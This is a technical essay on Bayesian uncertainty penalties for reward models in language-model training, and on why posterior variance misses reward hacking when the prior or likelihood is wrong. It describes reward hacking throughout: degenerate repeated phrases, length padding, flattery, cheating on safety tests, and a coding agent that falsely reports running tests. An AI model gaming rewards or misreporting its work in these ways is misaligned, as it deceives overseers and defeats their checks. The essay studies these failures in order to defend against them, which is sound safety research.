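# Bayesian uncertainty as a guard against reward hacking when the prior is misspecified

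## How a Bayesian reward model is meant to prevent reward hacking

Reward hacking means increasing a learned or specified reward without improving what it was meant to measure, or even while making it worse. It is a constant problem in training large language models. Developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so they train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Wherever the reward model scores a bad answer too high, training pushes the language model towards that answer.

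A Bayesian reward model, one proposed defence against reward hacking, gives each answer a distribution over scores instead of a single number. The distribution should be wider for answers unlike those in the training data, and a high score counts for less when the distribution is wide. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) built a defence of this kind for language models in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. But the width also depends on the prior, a probability distribution over the network's parameters. People have to choose the prior before seeing any data, and they mostly choose one that is easy to compute with.

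### Fitting a reward model and optimizing against it

The training data for a reward model are comparisons. Each one consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, of which a person (or another model) preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. The reward model is a network with weights $\theta$ that maps a prompt and a response to a number $r_\theta(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparison, turns two such numbers into a probability:

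$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta=r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)$ is the lead of the preferred response over the other. Equal scores give a coin flip. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points 95%. Training adjusts $\theta$ to maximize the average logarithm of this probability over the comparisons that people actually made.

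The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so the comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. The labels also record only which response was preferred, not how confidently. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a preference held with 51% confidence and one held with 99% confidence get the same hard label, which makes the fitted probabilities less reliable.

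There are two common ways to optimize against the finished reward model. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. The language model itself does not change. The usual measure of how hard this pushes is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of selected responses and the original one, a quantity that is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they separate:

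$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is about 1.8 for $n=16$ and only about 8.4 for $n=12{,}500$, so the pressure grows slowly with the number of samples. Yang and colleagues use the formula but note that later work proved it to be an upper bound, not an exact value.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model's own weights. It looks for the policy $\pi$, meaning the distribution over responses, that maximizes

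$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before this stage and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The exact solution is $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Errors in the reward therefore enter through an exponential. If the reward model overrates a response by $3\beta$, the optimal policy makes that response about twenty times as likely, relative to the alternatives, as a correct score would have made it.

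Yang and colleagues give an example of what this leads to. They show a language model's response to a request for an example of a company that gives back to the community. After long training against a small reward model, the language model responded with a string of phrases about ensuring "integrity and integrity" and "quality and quality". The small reward model scored this response at 7.1. The gold reward model, a stronger model whose scores are treated as the truth in synthetic experiments of this sort, scored it at −0.9.

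That answer is obviously bad, but other forms of reward hacking are harder to notice. Hahami and colleagues include flattering the user and padding the answer's length among these. For agents that carry out tasks on a computer, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". This is still a problem. In model reports from November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists cheating in 18.6% of runs for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

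### From one set of weights to many

Ordinary training returns a single $\theta$, but the data rarely determine it uniquely. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that a finite set of observations is compatible with infinitely many rules, so any learner needs some preference among rules before it can generalize. Neural networks are an extreme case, since even a two-layer network with more parameters than training examples can fit any labelling of those examples. Many weight settings will therefore agree on the training comparisons but disagree about responses far from them.

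The Bayesian approach keeps all of these settings and weights them by plausibility. With $D$ for the data, Bayes' rule reads

$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}.$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the prior, usually a Gaussian centred on zero with variance $1/\lambda$ for every weight. The likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$ is, for a reward model, the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities of all the observed preferences. The left-hand side is the posterior. To predict an outcome $z$ for a new input $x_*$, one averages the predictions of all weight settings under the posterior, which gives the posterior predictive distribution:

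$$p(z\mid x_*,D)=\int p(z\mid x_*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

Each plausible $\theta$ gives a response its own score $r_\theta(x,y)$, so the score is also a random quantity, with mean $\mu(x,y)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x,y)$. The whole defence against reward hacking depends on this posterior variance.

It is a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from lack of knowledge and that more data could remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcomes themselves, and more data would leave it where it was. For a single comparison the two add up exactly. If $p_\theta$ is the probability that one response beats the other under weights $\theta$, and $\bar p$ is its posterior average, then

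$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\,p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\,]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Suppose $\bar p$ is one half. If every plausible $\theta$ gives one half because people are split between the two answers, then all of the total uncertainty, 0.25, is aleatoric. If instead half of the plausible values of $\theta$ give 0.9 and the other half give 0.1, then 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 is epistemic. A standard reward model outputs one half in both cases. Its Bradley-Terry probability, whether near 50% or near 100%, therefore doesn't show whether epistemic uncertainty is high.

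### Computing the posterior

Nobody can evaluate the posterior of a large network exactly, and several approximations are in use.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the weights a random momentum and simulates their motion over a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior. An accept-or-reject step corrects for errors in the simulation. In the long run, the samples come from the true posterior, but each step needs a pass over the entire dataset, so researchers use the method mainly as a reference on small problems.

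Stochastic-gradient sampling computes each update from a small random batch of data and adds noise to it, so the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of settling at a minimum. It takes about as much computation as ordinary training, but batch noise and finite step sizes make the sampled distribution somewhat different from the intended one.

Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with a product of independent distributions, typically one Gaussian per weight, and adjusts their means and variances to bring the product as close as possible to the true posterior. Assuming independence reduces the compute required but tends to make the variances too small.

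The Laplace approximation trains the network in the usual way to find the most probable weights, then fits a Gaussian around them. The Gaussian is narrow where the log posterior curves sharply and wide where it is flat. Yang and colleagues apply the method only to a small set of added low-rank weight matrices (LoRA), which keeps the computation manageable for a language model.

Ensembles are a substitute for a posterior. One trains several copies of the network from different random starting points, or on the data in a different order, and treats the spread of their scores as $\sigma$.

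Of these, the Laplace approximation gives the variance in a form simple enough to read. Let $g$ be the gradient of the score $r_\theta(x,y)$ with respect to the weights, and let $H$ be the curvature of the negative log likelihood, both taken at the fitted weights. Then

$$\sigma^2(x,y)\approx g^\top (H+\lambda I)^{-1} g.$$

$H$ accumulates as comparisons are added. If a response's score depends on combinations of weights that the comparisons have constrained, $H$ is large in that direction and the variance is small. If the score depends only on combinations that no comparison has constrained, $H$ contributes nothing and the variance is $\lVert g\rVert^2/\lambda$. Halving $\lambda$ then doubles the variance for the same fitted weights.

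### Two kinds of temperature

In practice there is often one more dial. A temperature $T$ sharpens the posterior when it is below 1 and flattens it when it is above 1, and $T=1$ is ordinary Bayes. The literature contains two versions that are easy to confuse. A cold posterior raises the likelihood and the prior to the same power, with $T<1$:

$$p_{\text{cold}}(\theta\mid D)\propto\big[\,p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,\big]^{1/T}.$$

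A likelihood-tempered posterior leaves the prior alone:

$$p_{\text{temp}}(\theta\mid D)\propto p(D\mid\theta)^{1/T}\,p(\theta).$$

In both, setting $T=0.1$ makes each comparison count ten times. Papers on the likelihood-tempered form often use $\eta=1/T$ and call $\eta$ the learning rate, but it is unrelated to the step size in gradient descent.

Cooling the whole posterior weakens a guard built on variance more broadly than tempering only the likelihood, because cooling also narrows the prior, changing a Gaussian's variance from $1/\lambda$ to $T/\lambda$. Under the Laplace approximation, a cold posterior keeps the same centre and multiplies every variance by $T$. At $T=0.01$, every standard deviation is therefore a tenth of what it was, on familiar and unfamiliar responses alike. Likelihood tempering with $T<1$ shrinks the variance only in directions that the data inform, and leaves it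 at $\lVert g\rVert^2/\lambda$ in the others. Some Bayesian neural networks predict better at $T$ below 1, which is called the cold posterior effect. Cooling a reward model to improve its predictions therefore also reduces the uncertainty that the guard uses to detect unfamiliar responses.

### The penalty and the conditions it needs

The guard itself is one line. Before optimizing, replace the score by

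$$\tilde r(x,y)=\mu(x,y)-k\,\sigma(x,y)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \tilde r(x,y)=\mu(x,y)-k\,\sigma^2(x,y),$$

with $k>0$ chosen by the designer. Take two invented responses, one with mean 7 and standard deviation 3, the other with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. Without a penalty the 7 wins. With $k=2$ on the standard deviation the penalized scores are 1 and 2, and the safer response wins. With $k=1$ they are 4 and 2.5, and the suspicious one gets through. So the guard has no force apart from the size of $k$, and theory offers limited help in choosing it, although Hahami and colleagues do derive the variance form, with $k=1/(2\beta)$, from a worst-case argument.

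A stricter variant is a veto. If $\sigma^2(x,y)$ exceeds a threshold, the system ignores the score and returns a default answer, asks a person, or sends the case to a stronger judge. The veto discards more good answers than the penalty does, but no score is high enough to override it.

What has to be true for the penalty to work? Let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true reward, on the same scale as the learned one, and suppose that for every response the optimizer can reach,

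$$\mu(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\le k\,\sigma(x,y).$$

In words, the reward model never overrates a response by more than $k$ standard deviations. It follows at once that $\tilde r\le r^*$, so whatever penalized score the optimizer achieves, the true reward is at least that high. Suppose the same bound also holds for underrating. Then the response $\hat y$ with the highest penalized score satisfies

$$r^*(x,\hat y)\ \ge\ r^*(x,y)-2k\,\sigma(x,y)\quad\text{for every reachable } y.$$

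The loss relative to the best response is at most $2k$ times the reward model's standard deviation for that best response. The method's main attraction is that this bound does not depend on how badly the reward model misjudges the worst responses. The model may be very wrong about some responses, provided that its variance is large for them.

This protection depends almost entirely on the variance being large wherever the error is large, for every response the optimizer can find. If this condition holds only on average, optimization can find the exceptions. Held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data test the reward model where it is most likely to be right, so they provide little evidence that the condition holds for the strange text that a long reinforcement-learning run produces.

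The method also requires errors to show up as disagreement between plausible settings of the weights. Suppose that the people who labelled the data consistently favoured longer answers. Every plausible setting will then reward length, so the scores of a padded answer will agree closely and $\sigma$ will be small where the error is large. More data of the same kind make this shared error worse, because they shrink $\sigma$ further without moving $\mu$ towards the truth. Ensembles have the same weakness because their members can fail together, as both Yang and colleagues and Hahami and colleagues acknowledge.

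If $\sigma$ is too small by a factor of ten everywhere, a designer who knows this can correct it by multiplying $k$ by ten. But no value of $k$ helps if $\sigma$ is lower for hacked answers than for honest ones. $\sigma$ also has to be low on good answers. If it is equally large for every response, it satisfies the inequality above but is useless, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranking.

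The variance also has to measure epistemic uncertainty about the reward, not label noise or uncertainty about an offset shared by all responses to the prompt. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores, so part of $\sigma^2$ for a single response can reflect uncertainty about that level, which doesn't affect which of two responses is better.

Finally, the computed variance has to be close to the variance Bayes' rule would give. An approximation that captures one cluster of plausible weights and misses the others will underestimate it. Using a small sample adds further error. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of a variance estimate from $K$ samples at $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, or about 71% for an ensemble of five.

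More computing power can fix that last problem, but it cannot fix the prior. Bayes' rule guarantees sensible variances only if the prior and the likelihood describe how the data arose. Otherwise the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its weights matches the truth, or that the prior gives almost no probability to any setting that does. This is normal for a neural network with a Gaussian prior chosen for convenience. The variance also depends most on the prior, and least on the data, for unfamiliar responses, which is where optimization tends to end up.

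## Theory: what posterior variance measures when the model is wrong

If no setting of a reward model's weights matches the true reward, the posterior still narrows as comparisons come in, but around the wrong value. Its width does not measure how wrong the model is.

### Where the posterior settles

The standard result for models that can represent the truth is the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. In a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior approaches a Gaussian as data accumulate, centred close to the true parameter value and with a spread that matches the sampling error of the best available estimate. A 95% credible set, a region that holds 95% of the posterior probability, then contains the true value in about 95% of datasets. This is the usual justification for treating posterior variance as a measure of reliability.

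Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out what happens when the model is wrong. Write $p_0$ for the distribution that produced the data and $p_\theta$ for the model's distribution at parameter value $\theta$. The posterior concentrates on

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta),$$

the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the truth in KL divergence. Statisticians call it the pseudo-true value. After $n$ observations,

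$$p(\theta\mid D)\approx N\!\left(\hat\theta_n,\ \tfrac1n V^{-1}\right),$$

where $\hat\theta_n$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate and $V$ is the average curvature, per observation, of the negative log likelihood at $\theta^*$. The prior has dropped out of this formula. So has the distance between $p_{\theta^*}$ and $p_0$. A slightly wrong model and a badly wrong one can have the same $V$, and then they have the same posterior variance.

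For a reward model, let $b(x,y)=r_{\theta^*}(x,y)-r^*(x,y)$ be the amount by which the closest wrong model overrates a response. As the number of observations $n$ grows, the posterior standard deviation of the score shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, but $b$ does not change. If $b$ is 0.5 and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt n$, the model overrates the response by five standard deviations with 100 observations and by fifty with 10,000. A designer who tunes the penalty weight $k$ on a small dataset and then collects a hundred times as much data of the same kind has to multiply $k$ by ten to keep the same protection.

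"Closest" means closest on average over the prompts and responses in the training data. Errors on text that never appears there do not count towards the KL divergence, so $\theta^*$ can fit ordinary answers well but fit the output of a long optimization run badly.

Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, note that $\theta^*$ has no real-life interpretation in general, although some wrong models still recover a useful feature of the truth, such as its mean. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) gives a worked example in which the posterior mean moves further from the known parameters as the misspecification grows. An alternative posterior, fitted to make good predictions on average, keeps more uncertainty in this example, but its mean also moves away from those parameters.

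*Bernstein-von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) lists the theorem's conditions, which include a single best parameter value and a curvature that is positive in every direction. The posterior may not even settle on $\theta^*$, and Grünwald and van Ommen found a misspecified regression in which it does not. Large neural networks generally fail Bochkina's conditions, because many weight settings give identical predictions on the training data. In directions where the curvature is zero, the prior continues to affect the posterior however much data is collected.

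### Credible sets with the wrong width

Even as a statement about $\theta^*$, the posterior variance is usually off. $V^{-1}/n$ is the amount by which the estimate would vary between datasets if the model were right. The actual variation is

$$\frac1n\,V^{-1}S\,V^{-1},\qquad S=\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\nabla\log p_{\theta^*}\,(\nabla\log p_{\theta^*})^\top\right].$$

Statisticians call $V^{-1}SV^{-1}$ the sandwich covariance because $S$ sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$. Here $S$ is the covariance of the log likelihood's gradient across observations. If the model is correct, $S=V$ and the product reduces to $V^{-1}$, but if the model is wrong, $S$ can be larger or smaller than $V$.

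In a simple case from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance fixed at 1, but the data have variance $\tau^2$. The posterior concentrates around the true mean, but its 95% interval has half-width $1.96/\sqrt n$ instead of the correct $1.96\,\tau/\sqrt n$. The interval therefore contains the true mean in about 49% of datasets if $\tau=3$ and 99.99% if $\tau=0.5$, however large $n$ is. Wu and Martin say the gap between actual and stated coverage can be arbitrarily large, and *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) reports both overconfident and overcautious sets in models with grouped data.

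Copying data causes the same failure. Suppose the training set contains ten copies of every example, and we treat each group of ten as one observation. The curvature $V$ and the gradient are then ten times as large, so $S$ is a hundred times as large. The sandwich covariance stays the same, as it should, because copying adds no information. But the posterior variance falls to a tenth, so a set with 95% stated coverage now contains its target only about 46% of the time.

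*Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) points out that when the prior is misspecified, an agent that chooses actions by sampling from its posterior no longer tries each action in proportion to the chance that it is best. A misspecified prior also means that the same $k$ in a variance penalty can be too strict for one reward model and too lax for another.

One repair is to keep the centre of the posterior and replace its covariance with the sandwich covariance. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, showed that this generally lowers the expected loss in large samples. But his result concerns inference about $\theta^*$, so the corrected interval has the correct width but may still be centred on the wrong value.

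Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, asked what a Bayesian would have to believe to act as though the pseudo-true value $\theta^*$ were the true value. They studied a class of linear models common in economics and assumed that the distribution of the data is known exactly, so that no sampling error remains. Within the class of priors they considered, a posterior that concentrates on $\theta^*$ corresponds to a belief that the misspecification is negligible. If the data contradict the model, mixing in even a tiny share of a fixed prior that allows misspecification of any size leaves the posterior spread out. An ordinary posterior omits this uncertainty because it assumes the model is correct.

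Andrews and colleagues construct intervals that are centred on the pseudo-true value and widen as the model's misfit to the data grows. These would help with a reward model that visibly fails to fit the comparisons it was trained on. But if the labellers consistently favour length and the model can represent that preference, there is no misfit, and the formula gives an interval of zero width.

### Bias that the variance leaves out

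The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of the noise in the outcome, the squared bias and the variance of the prediction. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that bias is part of epistemic uncertainty, since it comes from not knowing the truth, but that the usual estimates include only variance. The paper also argues that using a flexible network does not eliminate bias. A large enough network can represent the truth, but finite data and regularization (the pressure towards simple or small-weight solutions that training needs for generalization) still pull the fitted function away from it.

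Their demonstration uses a curve that oscillates quickly on the left of its range, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where there is a lot. They trained a deep ensemble, several networks that each output a mean and a noise level. On the left, every network smoothed over the oscillations in the same way, so the ensemble's disagreement, which measures epistemic uncertainty, stayed low even though the predictions were systematically wrong. The estimated noise rose instead, because the networks modeled their errors as noise. A guard that used only epistemic uncertainty would not have flagged these errors.

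Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, responds with a condition under which the variance can be trusted. Take all inputs to which a classifier assigns the same distribution of predicted probabilities, with mean $m$. Let $p$ be the actual frequency of the outcome among those inputs, and let $\phi$ be a random draw from the distribution. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(p-\phi)^2]=(p-m)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\phi).$$

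Hoarau calls the classifier epistemically calibrated if the left-hand side equals $\mathrm{Var}(\phi)$ for every such group. By the identity, this is equivalent to $p=m$, so the variance equals the squared error exactly when the bias is zero. One can test this condition on labelled data, but not on kinds of responses that nobody has labelled. The condition also constrains only averages, so an optimizer can find exceptions within a group.

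Some work on reward hacking assumes the link between variance and error. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) explicitly assumes that the expected size of the reward error is at most some increasing function of ensemble disagreement and annotator disagreement. An error shared by the ensemble members and annotators breaks this assumption unless the function is already large at zero disagreement, in which case a penalty based on it is about the same for every response.

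### Directions in which the data never vary

A linear model makes the role of the prior explicit. Let a response have features $z$ and score $w^\top z$, and suppose that people rate responses directly, with Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$. (With ratings, the Laplace formula for the variance is exact.) With a prior $w\sim N(0,I/\lambda)$, the log posterior is

$$-\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_i (y_i-w^\top z_i)^2-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2+\text{const}.$$

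This is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is exactly Gaussian, and its covariance is the inverse of the curvature:

$$\Sigma=(\lambda I+H)^{-1},\qquad H=\frac{1}{s^2}\sum_i z_i z_i^\top .$$

$\lambda$ is the precision, or inverse variance, that the prior contributes in every direction, and $H$ is the precision that the data contribute. The ratings $y_i$ don't appear in $\Sigma$, so the variance depends on which responses people rated and on the assumed noise, but not on whether the model fits the ratings.

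Now take the eigenvectors $e_j$ of $H$, with eigenvalues $h_j$. The variance of a score splits into separate contributions:

$$\sigma^2(z)=\sum_j\frac{(e_j^\top z)^2}{\lambda+h_j}.$$

If the training features have no component along $e_j$, then $h_j=0$ and the weight in that direction keeps its prior mean and its prior variance $1/\lambda$. Both change little if $h_j$ is positive but much smaller than $\lambda$.

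In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues derive the same covariance for linear regression and prove a counterpart for neural networks. If all training inputs lie in a hyperplane and the first-layer weights have independent Gaussian priors, then the component of those weights perpendicular to the hyperplane has a posterior identical to its prior. Their measurements on image classifiers agree with this result.

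#### Quality and length

Suppose a response has two features, quality $z_1$ and length $z_2$, and the true reward is $z_1$ alone. In every training example $z_1=z_2$, so better answers are always longer. The data precision is zero along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and 10,000 along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which is what 5,000 ratings of responses at $(1,1)$ would give with noise of variance 1.

The data establish that the two weights add up to about 1. They contain nothing on how to divide that 1 between quality and length. The prior treats the features alike, so the posterior mean gives each a weight of about one half. Consider an honest response $(1,1)$, with true reward 1, and a padded one $(0,10)$, with true reward 0. The padded response scores about 5. Its variance is

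$$\sigma^2(0,10)=\frac{50}{\lambda+10{,}000}+\frac{50}{\lambda},$$

and almost all of it comes from the second term. The table gives the results for two values of $\lambda$.

| Prior precision | Response | Mean score | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=1$ | honest (1,1) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| $\lambda=1$ | padded (0,10) | 5.00 | 7.07 | −2.07 |
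| $\lambda=100$ | honest (1,1) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| $\lambda=100$ | padded (0,10) | 4.95 | 0.71 | 4.24 |

With $\lambda=1$ the guard works and the honest response wins. With $\lambda=100$ the padded response wins easily, and the designer would need $k$ of about 5.7 to stop it. The winner changes near $\lambda=3$. Yet the fit to the training data hardly changes. The two priors predict scores of 1.00 and 0.99 for a typical training response, so held-out data from the same source would hardly distinguish them.

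The data do provide some evidence against $\lambda=100$. This prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1, but the fitted weight along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ is about 0.7, seven standard deviations from zero. Choosing $\lambda$ to make the observed ratings as probable as possible would give a value of about 2, and with $\lambda=2$ the honest response wins. This sensible check would have caught the mistake here, but it relies on assuming that weights have the same scale in the uncovered direction as in the covered one, which the data cannot test.

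Two priors can fit the data equally well and give the same response the same posterior variance, even though the error is about a hundred times larger under one of them. Suppose the quality weight has a prior variance of 1 and the length weight has a prior variance of 0.01. The posterior then assigns nearly all the credit to quality, and the padded response has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.0. If we swap the two variances, nearly all the credit goes to length, and the padded response has a mean of 9.9 with the same standard deviation.

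### Copied and altered examples

Developers often enlarge a training set by adding exact or altered copies of its examples, and the two kinds of copy affect the posterior variance very differently.

Counting every example ten times raises the data precision along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ from 10,000 to 100,000 and leaves the precision along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ at zero. With $\lambda=1$, the honest response's standard deviation falls from 0.014 to 0.0045, and the padded response's stays at 7.07. Likelihood tempering with $T=0.1$ has the same effect. The reward model becomes overconfident about ordinary responses, but its uncertainty still guards against padding.

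Suppose instead that the developer adds, for each of the 5,000 responses at $(1,1)$, a copy at $(1,2)$ with the same rating. This encodes the view that making an answer longer doesn't change its value. The data precision becomes

$$H=5{,}000\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\3&5\end{pmatrix},$$

which is positive in every direction. The posterior mean moves to about $(1,0)$, the right answer. The padded response now scores about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and it loses even without a penalty. It also loses with $\lambda=100$, so the choice of prior has stopped mattering much.

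That information about length comes from the developer's assumption, not from raters. Each copy has the same rating as its original, including the noise, so the least-squares weight on length is exactly zero whatever the ratings are. The posterior is computed as if that assumption were 5,000 independent observations.

If the assumption is wrong, the model can make a large error while reporting a small standard deviation. Suppose the true reward is $z_1-0.2z_2$, so people slightly dislike length. The responses at $(1,1)$ now get ratings of about 0.8, as do the copies at $(1,2)$, and the fitted weights are about $(0.8,0)$. A long response of slightly better quality, $(1.3,10)$, then scores 1.04 with a standard deviation of 0.16. After a one-standard-deviation penalty its score is 0.88, which is still higher than the honest response's 0.79. Its true reward is −0.7, so the model has overrated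 it by more than ten standard deviations. Without the altered copies, and with $\lambda=1$, the standard deviation for this response would have been about 6, and the penalty would have rejected it.

Low variance after augmentation can therefore mean either that people rated varied responses or that a developer decided the variation was irrelevant, and we can't tell which from the variance alone.

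### Which errors more data remove

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, states that, as a general rule, in models with a fixed, finite set of parameters, the influence of a wrong prior fades as the sample grows, while the effect of a wrong likelihood generally doesn't. In reward models, the influence of a wrong prior fades only if the data vary in the direction where the prior is wrong.

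In the quality-and-length example, another million ratings of responses with $z_1=z_2$ would leave the padded response's standard deviation where the prior put it. A much smaller number of ratings would reduce it if quality and length differed in some of the rated responses. Suppose such ratings raised the data precision along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ from 0 to 900, less than a tenth of what it is in the other direction. With $\lambda=100$, the padded response's score would then drop from 4.95 to about 0.45, below the honest response's. In this sense a wrong prior is the easiest of the possible faults to correct, provided that the new ratings cover different kinds of responses.

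A wrong likelihood is harder to correct. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes each response to a prompt has one fixed utility, and that labels vary only because annotators add random biases with a logistic distribution. This assumption fails when annotators want different things. If 60% of them prefer response A by one unit of utility and 40% prefer response B by ten units, B is better by 3.4 units on average. But A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fitted model puts A ahead by $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. The posterior standard deviation of that lead is about 0.02 after 10,000 comparisons and 0.002 after a million. With more data, the posterior predicts the votes accurately but concentrates on the wrong ranking by average utility.

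*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that, in general, when labels depend on something the model does not see, such as who the annotator is, Bradley-Terry learning ranks responses by Borda count rather than by average utility. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this kind of aggregation as the limit of infinitely many comparisons and a fully expressive reward model, so neither more data nor a larger network would remove it. A different kind of data might help here too. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices cannot identify the different types of annotator, and doing so would require rankings of three or more responses. Whether ranking by Borda count is an error depends on what the developer wanted the reward to measure. If the aim was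 average benefit, it is an error, and the posterior variance does not reflect it.

The remaining case is a missing feature. Suppose a reward model for coding agents reads only the agent's final message, while the true reward also depends on whether the agent ran the tests it reports. Two agents can send the same message, one truthfully and one not. The model gives both the same score under every weight setting, so the posterior variance of the difference between their scores is zero for every prior and any amount of data. No value of $k$ separates them. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) notes that when the truth lies outside the model class, part of the error is irreducible, but that this may be harmless if one only needs to rank inputs by uncertainty and the irreducible part doesn't change their order. It does change the order of these two agents, because the hidden error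 is larger for the one that lied.

Adding the missing input, here the log of commands the agent ran, makes the error reducible but doesn't immediately remove it. If every agent in the training data told the truth about its tests, the new feature never varies separately from the message. As with length in the earlier example, the prior then sets its variance until someone collects cases in which the message and the log disagree.

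## Theory: what optimization does to errors that the posterior does not show

Optimization selects responses with high scores, and a score can be high because the response is good or because the reward model overestimates it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists the growth of estimation errors under optimization as one of the field's main open problems.

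### Picking the best of many estimates

Decision analysts call the simplest version of the problem the optimizer's curse. Suppose several options are all worth 0, and each estimate of their value has an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the highest of three estimates is too high by about 0.85 on average, and the highest of thirty by about 2. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest one is likely to have a positive error. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the choice may still be a good one, even though its value is overestimated.

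Bayes' rule removes the curse if the prior is right. If the true values vary between options with a standard deviation of 1, as the errors do, the posterior mean of each option is half its estimate. The highest of thirty estimates averages about 2.89, so its posterior mean averages about 1.44, as does the true value of the chosen option. Adding more options would not create a gap between these two averages. *The E-Posterior* (2023) states more generally that if the prior truly describes one's beliefs, posterior expectations correctly assess every decision rule, including rules that pick a maximum.

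Now suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, while the prior still has 1. The same calculation predicts 1.14 for the chosen option, but its true value averages 0.46. A variance penalty would not change the choice, because all thirty options have the same posterior variance.

Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, raises this objection against Bayesian uncertainty about objectives in general. Averaging several wrong objectives produces another wrong objective. Even if the average includes the true objective, strong optimization can sacrifice it entirely for gains on the others, unless it has more than half the weight. The *AISC team report* (2023), from the AI Safety Camp research programme, agrees that maximizing the posterior mean would be optimal with ideal beliefs. But a designer can only approximate those beliefs, and the approximation is itself a proxy that optimization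 can exploit. An uncertainty penalty is therefore best understood as protection against a wrong posterior, and its size has to be based on something other than that posterior.

### A worst case with a price

Hahami and colleagues get the size from an imagined adversary. Let $p$ be the posterior distribution of one response's score. The adversary may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$ in order to make the expected reward low, but pays $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence from $p$. The effective reward is what remains after the adversary has done its worst:

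$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

To solve this, define $C=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and the tilted distribution $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, which moves probability towards low rewards. Writing out the logarithms shows that for every $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)=-\beta\log C+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

The last term is never negative and is zero when $Q=Q^*$, so the minimum is

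$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

For a Gaussian posterior the expectation is $e^{-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/2\beta^2}$, and the effective reward becomes $\mu-\sigma^2/2\beta$. The adversary lowers the mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$, and the KL penalty offsets half of that reduction.

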